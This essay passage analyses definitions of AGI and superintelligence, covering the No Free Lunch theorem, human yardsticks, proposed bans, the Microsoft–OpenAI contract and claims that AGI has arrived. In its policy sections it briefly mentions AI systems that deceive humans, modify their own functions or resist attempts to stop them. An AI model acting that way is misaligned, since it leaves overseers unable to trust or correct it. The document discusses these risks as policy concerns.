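### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues take the No Free Lunch theorem to mean that no single learning method works best for every problem. There are in fact several such theorems, the first of them due to David Wolpert. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a version for programs that learn from examples. Let *d* be the examples and Φ the program's expected error on cases outside them. If every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely, then, for common ways of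 counting errors, any two programs A and B satisfy:

E(Φ | *d*, A) = E(Φ | *d*, B)

So on cases they have not seen, all learning methods do equally well on average. Suppose it has been sunny for ten days. One forecaster predicts that the next two days will be sunny, and another predicts that neither will be. The table shows how many days each gets right.

| Next two days | "The same" | "The opposite" |
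|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| Sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, sun | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The averages are equal because every row has the same weight. If two more days of sun had a 70% chance and each of the other rows had a 10% chance, the first forecaster would average 1.6 correct days and the second 0.4.

The theorem therefore depends on an assumption that few people would accept about the real world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

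Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which the theorem holds for search problems, such as finding the highest point on a map. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if shuffling the values in any of them always produces another problem in the set. Maps of real landscapes do not meet this condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would give neighbouring points unrelated heights, and the result would not look like any landscape on Earth. The paper reports that sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

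Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. At most about one in a million random files can be compressed by even 21 bits, but real data sets can usually be compressed much further because they contain patterns. The patterns in different fields also have something in common. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and neural networks designed for computer vision learned to make good predictions from them, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner can work in many fields if it can represent many kinds of pattern but prefers simple ones.

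Wolpert denies that his theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He earlier took a stronger position, calling the uniform case "the average case", as quoted in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). That paper argues that his critics should have asked him to justify assuming that all problems are equally likely, instead of accepting that they had to justify a different assumption.

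Wolpert also rightly warns that showing that real problems are not all equally likely does not establish which method suits them. Goldblum and colleagues propose that a preference for simple patterns does, and their experiments support this. Nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, but specialized systems depend on that assumption too. AlphaFold, for example, relies on new proteins resembling old ones, so this uncertainty is not a reason to prefer specialized systems.

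### How much does breadth cost?

Breadth could still reduce performance. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives a simple example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote it in response to an essay in which Chollet used No Free Lunch to deny that general intelligence exists.

Imagine a specialist that always gives a 73% chance that a coin will land heads. A more general method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance after *M* heads and *N* tails as:

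(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If a coin lands heads 73 times in 100 flips, Laplace's general rule gives 74/102, or 72.5%, almost the same as the specialist's 73%. If another coin lands heads 7 times in 100, the rule gives 7.8%, while the specialist still predicts 73%. The rule does almost as well as the specialist on the specialist's coin and far better on the other. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate approaches a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip.

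The example also lets us call Laplace's rule more general than the specialist without comparing either to a person. But coins are much easier to predict than proteins, so the example can't show that breadth always requires little sacrifice.

Goldfeder and colleagues think generality takes a lot of energy. If a system divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each would get almost none. This argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, which would hold even with unlimited energy, though they present it as another way to state the theorem. It also holds only if learning one task does not help with others, but a child who learns to read can use the skill in every school subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can do harm when they compete for the same parts of a network.

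AlphaFold is the paper's best evidence for specialization. The paper argues that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry probably couldn't match a specialist at proteins, which may be true if the two have equal resources. But the paper makes an exception for a system with specialized parts, and notes that some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. Such a system is still broad when judged as a whole, so Step 6 is as much an argument about how to build broad systems as an argument against building them.

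### Is the replacement free of the human standard?

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Human abilities therefore determine most of the tasks and the level to beat. The formal definition is stricter than the paper's abstract, which requires only that SAI be able to learn to exceed humans at "anything important" that they can do.

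This is consistent with the paper's objection, which is to calling a human-based standard "general", because the paper doesn't call SAI general. Its definition of SAI still measures systems against humans, but by what they can learn instead of what they can already do, so a system with no skills yet could qualify.

A system that could learn every human task would need to be able to learn very broadly, even if each program it produced were as narrow as a chess engine. That breadth is close to what Goertzel means by AGI.

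This suggests that much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun has long disliked the term. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he said "I hate that term" in a talk and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. Yet he expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One participant in the online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI.

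Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it describes a whole field's goal, because researchers who think of people as the model of generality may aim only to imitate them. This is a fair criticism of definitions that require humanlike behaviour, but it is weaker against those that only set human ability as a minimum.

They also claim that SAI is easier to test. They object to the definition in OpenAI's charter because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. (They list this definition twice, once misattributed to Morris and colleagues.) But the list of tasks that an SAI must be able to learn grows in the same way. Testers could sample the tasks, but that would work equally well for OpenAI's definition.

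The paper proposes measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, but it doesn't set a required speed or say how to measure it. The method of measurement matters because AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person. A human professional needs years to learn the game, but AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, needed many more games than a person does. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful, and says only that others have proposed criteria such as economic value.

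### Shifting, vague and unprincipled

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to the human standard, which they call "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled", but not because they want to replace it with superiority at learning.

They use "shifting" to mean that people change the requirements when machines meet them. Chess was once considered a peak of human intellect, but it no longer seemed enough after computers mastered it. They quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Some of these changes were reasonable, since Deep Blue showed that chess needed less general ability than people had thought. Researchers can prevent the unreasonable ones by publishing their tests in advance.

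The standard is vague because nobody has settled which strengths make up for which weaknesses. A more exact definition can remove some of this vagueness, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

The charge that the standard is unprincipled is harder to answer, because making the standard precise still leaves it based on humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too. People learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, so a test based on human strengths will emphasize language, which is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our echolocation.

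Nothing about intelligence itself makes the human level special, but an arbitrary unit can still suit its purpose. Horsepower was useful to people who wanted to know how many horses an engine could replace, and using it didn't imply that a horse was the ideal engine.

### Why keep the human yardstick?

One reason to compare AI with people is that people have the broadest intelligence we know of. Apes and octopuses also have some breadth, but MIRI points out that octopuses can't walk on the Moon as people can. People also show that a finite system can have this much breadth, which answers the worry about feasibility, at least for definitions that require only a human range.

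Another reason is that human tasks are the ones we care about. Chollet says the value of any range of tasks is subjective, and that we would not recognize a system as intelligent if its range did not overlap with ours. He already sees signs of this with companies, markets and evolution, which adapt and achieve goals but are too unlike us for us to call them intelligent. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

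This argument conflates human interests with human abilities. People care about the structures of proteins, although nobody can predict them unaided. If we choose tasks because they matter to people, we should include many that people can't do, as Goldfeder and colleagues do.

Human comparisons also make test results easier to understand. A score of 70% could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether people usually get 40% or 99%. Researchers can give people the same test and find out. For tasks that nobody can do, researchers need another standard, such as whether a proof is valid or how closely a prediction matches an experiment.

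### Yardsticks without people

Learning efficiency is the most developed alternative. *Universal Intelligence* contrasts static tests, which measure what someone knows and can do now, with dynamic ones, in which a tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt. A young child would do badly on many static tests but might do well on a dynamic one. Giving people dynamic tests takes up a lot of the tester's time, and the tester may be biased. With machines, a program can do the testing.

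A dynamic test can measure a system's improvement without comparing it with a person's, but someone still has to decide which tasks the system should learn and how much prior knowledge to allow. Chollet thinks a fair comparison has to account for the knowledge people are born with, so the measurement still depends partly on humans.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures progress by how little people have to specify. Before training a network, engineers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as its size and how much it changes after each mistake. A more adaptive system would choose more of these itself. This differs from breadth, because a very large model can do many kinds of work without being able to reconfigure itself. But the number of settings is a poor measure on its own, since a program that gave the same answer to every question would need none.

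Even task length usually involves a human comparison, because forecasters tend to state it as the time a person would need, as in the 3.4-hour software tasks in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Counting steps instead would avoid that comparison, but a calculator would score very highly because it can carry out millions of steps of arithmetic without a mistake. The count would mean little unless the steps were equally difficult, and there is no agreed scale of difficulty for machines.

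Economic effect can also be measured with or without reference to human workers. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to do the tasks "for which humans get paid", which makes existing jobs the standard. We could instead add up the market value of everything a system produces, including things no worker could make. But this total would not measure breadth, since one very profitable narrow program could outscore a broad one. The total could also fall as AI improved, because work that machines can do almost for free soon sells for very little.

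## What the definitions change in policy, contracts and public claims

Politicians and companies have started to put definitions of AGI and superintelligence into bills, government orders and contracts. These definitions can determine which systems people may build or how much money one company owes another.

### Restricting breadth

Some proposals would allow superhuman narrow systems and restrict general ones. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* classifies systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has one, because it is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous. A very capable chatbot that acts only when asked has two, generality and intelligence. An AGI, as Aguirre defines it, has all three.

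The safety requirements become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. The developer of a system with all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system causes, even if the developer was careful. Aguirre would separately cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a system. He wants companies to build powerful tools that people control instead of general systems that could replace people.

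The scheme treats a superhuman narrow system as a useful product. But all three properties come in degrees, so regulators would still have to decide how much autonomy or generality counts as "high".

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is at least as strict as Bostrom's definition, because it compares AI with the best person at each task.

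Such a strict definition makes the ban easier to support because it exempts AlphaFold, chess engines and most other useful software. But it also makes the ban apply very late. In the earlier example, a system improves at ten tasks one after another and surpasses the best person at nine of them a year before it does so at all ten. If "essentially all" means all ten, the ban would not cover the system during that year.

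### A bill whose definition changed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026, and their definition of it changed within the month. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on September 23, their press release described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

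The first version is a parity definition, close to Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, so a ban on "superintelligence" would also have banned AGI. The second version requires superiority and greater breadth. The first version would probably ban the imaginary system that matches or beats the median practitioner at 65% of tasks and reaches the 99th percentile at 20%, because 65% of tasks is a broad range and matching people is enough. The second version would ban it if "human" means the median practitioner, but not if it means the best one.

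News reports shortened the definition further. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" without specifying in which domains. Taken literally, this would include a pocket calculator, since it outperforms people at arithmetic.

Under both of the sponsors' versions, a system also counts as a superintelligence if it is capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This test does not mention breadth, so a narrow system could qualify if it was dangerous enough. Bostrom's definition would exclude that system but include a harmless all-round superintelligence.

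The wording matters because the proposed penalties are severe. The sponsors' summary lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Researchers would need to know in advance whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, and neither description specifies which.

The bill avoids that problem in its temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training, but they can compare a system with people only once it exists. However, the threshold is a poor guide to breadth, because it would cover a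 very large model that only predicts the weather and miss a small, efficiently trained general model.

Neither version of the bill had become law when The Standard described them. Both had gone to committee, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the proposal was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### A system superhuman only at AI research

Suppose a system did AI research better than any person and was useless at everything else. It would not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it might be able to start the intelligence explosion that Good expected. A law that ignored it because it was narrow might therefore miss the most important case.

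A separate provision of the Sanders–Casar bill might apply. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

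Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a weaker rule on November 30, 2026. His outline for legislation, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Casar replied that Congress had to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

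The table shows how each proposal would treat the system.

| Proposal | Does it cover the system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | The system outperforms people at only one kind of work |
| Aguirre's classification | Yes, but not in the strictest category | It is highly intelligent and perhaps autonomous, but not general |
| Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity | It does not exceed people in most domains |
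| Sanders and Casar's ban on precursor characteristics | Probably | It could develop new AI or modify itself |
| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, if a company uses it to develop more advanced models | The rule depends on how people use a model |

Unlike most of the definitions of superintelligence, most of the rules about particular abilities and uses cover the system. But ordinary programming assistants already help people develop AI, and many programs change their own settings. If "modify its own functions" included all of them, the ban would cover far more than the case that worries Casar.

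Such a narrow system may also not be possible. AI research may require wide competence, as engineering probably does, in which case a ban on broad systems may cover the system after all. But the ban won't cover it if AI research allows shortcuts, as chess did. Lawmakers don't know which is true, so they have good reason to name the ability directly instead of relying on a definition of superintelligence.

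### Are narrow systems the nearer danger?

Sotos would go further and give narrow systems priority. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world can't harm anyone. It needs means of doing harm, such as weapons or biotechnology.
2. People already control such means.
3. A superintelligence would therefore add to a danger that people already pose.
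4. Savant software will give more people the ability to cause a catastrophe, and it will do so before any superintelligence exists.
5. Therefore, savant software is the more urgent danger.

An invented example shows why step 3 matters. Suppose 1,000 people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%. Adding a superintelligence that is as likely to do it as any one of these people would raise the total by only about 0.01 percentage points. Doubling the number of people would raise it to about 18%. On these assumptions, stopping the ability from spreading is much more useful than stopping one superintelligence.

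But the result depends on treating the superintelligence as one more person. If it had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 19%, about the same as if there were twice as many people. People who fear superintelligence think it would be much more dangerous than any individual, because it could invent new ways to do harm and could resist attempts to stop it. Sotos's argument is therefore strongest for the period before a superintelligence exists.

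Sotos's warning is still a good objection to any law that exempts a system just because it is narrow. Aguirre's classification partly addresses this, because a highly capable narrow system can still face safety requirements. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses it more directly by including help with weapons design among the precursor characteristics. Governments can act on the warning without accepting Sotos's ranking, because they can restrict dangerous narrow software and general systems at the same time.

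### What US officials now mean by "super intelligence"

In the US executive branch, "super intelligence" is now another name for AI. In Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the new terms the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

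This definition requires neither breadth nor superhuman performance. A chess engine recommends moves and a spam filter decides which messages to block, so both count as super intelligence, even if the filter often makes mistakes. "Narrow super intelligence" is therefore coherent under this definition, but it only means "narrow AI".

The reasons for the new name do not fit the definition very well. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name by the capabilities of "today's frontier systems" but also applies it to old and simple systems. Trump had also told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), John Croxton describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

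The order has little immediate legal effect. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies. But it gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to send him a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress could adopt the definition. If Congress used it to replace the current definition of AI, that could change which products existing laws cover. The order does not say whether the proposal will become public.

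In November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could be challenged on constitutional free speech grounds. If companies had to use the term in reports to investors, a firm with an ordinary sales forecasting program might have to call it super intelligence, and investors would then learn less from the term than they do now.

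The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology leaders signed on the same day as the order, is a voluntary agreement about safety controls. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it, and Arnold & Porter summarize its commitments, but neither reports a definition of "super intelligence". The commitments apply to companies that are "training and deploying frontier models", so in practice the word "frontier" determines which companies are covered. That is probably enough for a voluntary agreement among companies that know they are included. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and a law would have to specify which models are frontier models.

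Politicians can easily talk past each other because the word has two meanings. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar cited the remark the next day when he introduced his ban. If we apply Chalmers's test and avoid the word, part of the disagreement disappears, since Trump was talking about AI in general and Casar about systems too powerful to control. They still disagree, because Casar also wants to pause advanced AI development and Trump does not.

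### When AGI was a clause in a contract

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years its licence covered only the technology OpenAI built before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter, which is based on economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say it had reached AGI, Microsoft had one to deny it, and the definition was vague enough to support either position.

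The companies later agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits, The Information reported in December 2024. This definition is easier to check than the charter's, but like other tests based on earnings, it could count a profitable narrow program as AGI and exclude a broad system whose work sold cheaply.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim, but some of its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel's decision. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but its members could still disagree about what counted as AGI, because experts who required only breadth might have approved a system that others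 rejected for its weaknesses.

A further agreement in April 2026 removed the main consequences of announcing AGI, which would no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft or Microsoft's licence. The companies sensibly replaced the disputed definition with dates. The payments now run until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes, and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032.

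### Who says that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he thought "we've achieved AGI". The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He thought an AI might create a simple online service that became hugely popular for a while, but that 100,000 such AIs had no chance of building Nvidia.

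Huang's answer is much less dramatic when read with the question he was asked. The standard in that question is a single economic result, like Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and one lucky product could meet it. By Aguirre's standard, which requires AI to match the most capable people, Huang's remark about Nvidia would be evidence that AGI has not been achieved.

In September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here. If he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, the relevant evidence would be how much paid work Astra can do better than people, and with how little help. Much of the public argument was instead about a set of games.

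The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each game is unfamiliar and comes without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it is not simply the percentage of games solved.

The foundation published two scores for Astra on the day of its release. They differ because the foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember.

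| Harness | Astra's score | What the score is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% | Comparing models under equal conditions |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers | 99.9% | Showing what the model can do with its developer's tools |

The higher score is more relevant if OpenAI's memory features count as part of the system, and the lower one if they are only a workaround for a weakness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models.

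OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that it has little room left to improve. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. These statements are compatible because the test measures only how well a system learns a certain kind of new task. Chollet looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. As long as such tasks exist, AI lacks something that people have. When AI passes one test, researchers can look for another, so even a score of 99.9% removes only one piece of evidence against AGI and doesn't prove that AGI has arrived.

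A definition of AGI based on the ability to learn new skills efficiently requires more than success at one family of games. The foundation's reluctance to call a system that passes its test AGI is consistent with that definition. It would be changing the requirements after a machine had met them if it had promised to use the term for any system that passed.

### Does it matter whether we call it AGI?

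The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that it matters little whether a system counts as AGI. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a clear milestone because anyone could observe the explosion and its military importance was immediate. They see no equivalent level of ability at which AI would suddenly transform the economy, because businesses have to find uses for a new technology and reorganize their work around it, which can take decades. Businesses therefore can't base their plans on an announcement of AGI, nor can governments use one to decide which safety measures to adopt.

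Events since then partly support them. The main payments and rights between Microsoft and OpenAI no longer depend on AGI, and Amodei's proposed waiting period depends on how companies use a model, whatever they call it. Huang's and Brockman's statements were also of little use to anyone who didn't know which definition each man had in mind.

The argument is weaker where the word has legal consequences. If Congress banned superintelligence, the difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether a company had committed a crime. The point about slow adoption also applies mainly to effects that require many businesses to change. An AI company that built a system superhuman at AI research could use it internally on the day it was finished.

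In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a comparison that works as a reply, although he didn't write it as one. He observed that definitions blur as one approaches a place, and that this doesn't show the place is unreal. For example, a traveller can easily point to a city from a distance. Close up, it may be unclear whether the first houses belong to the city, a suburb or a separate village, but nobody concludes that the city doesn't exist.

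Irving's comparison explains why people might have agreed about AGI when it was far off but argue about it now. Most definitions gave the same result for Deep Blue, but they give different results for Astra. However, the comparison can't show that AGI is a single milestone. Breadth and performance can improve at different rates, so a system that can attempt almost any task may arrive years before one that can replace the best professionals.
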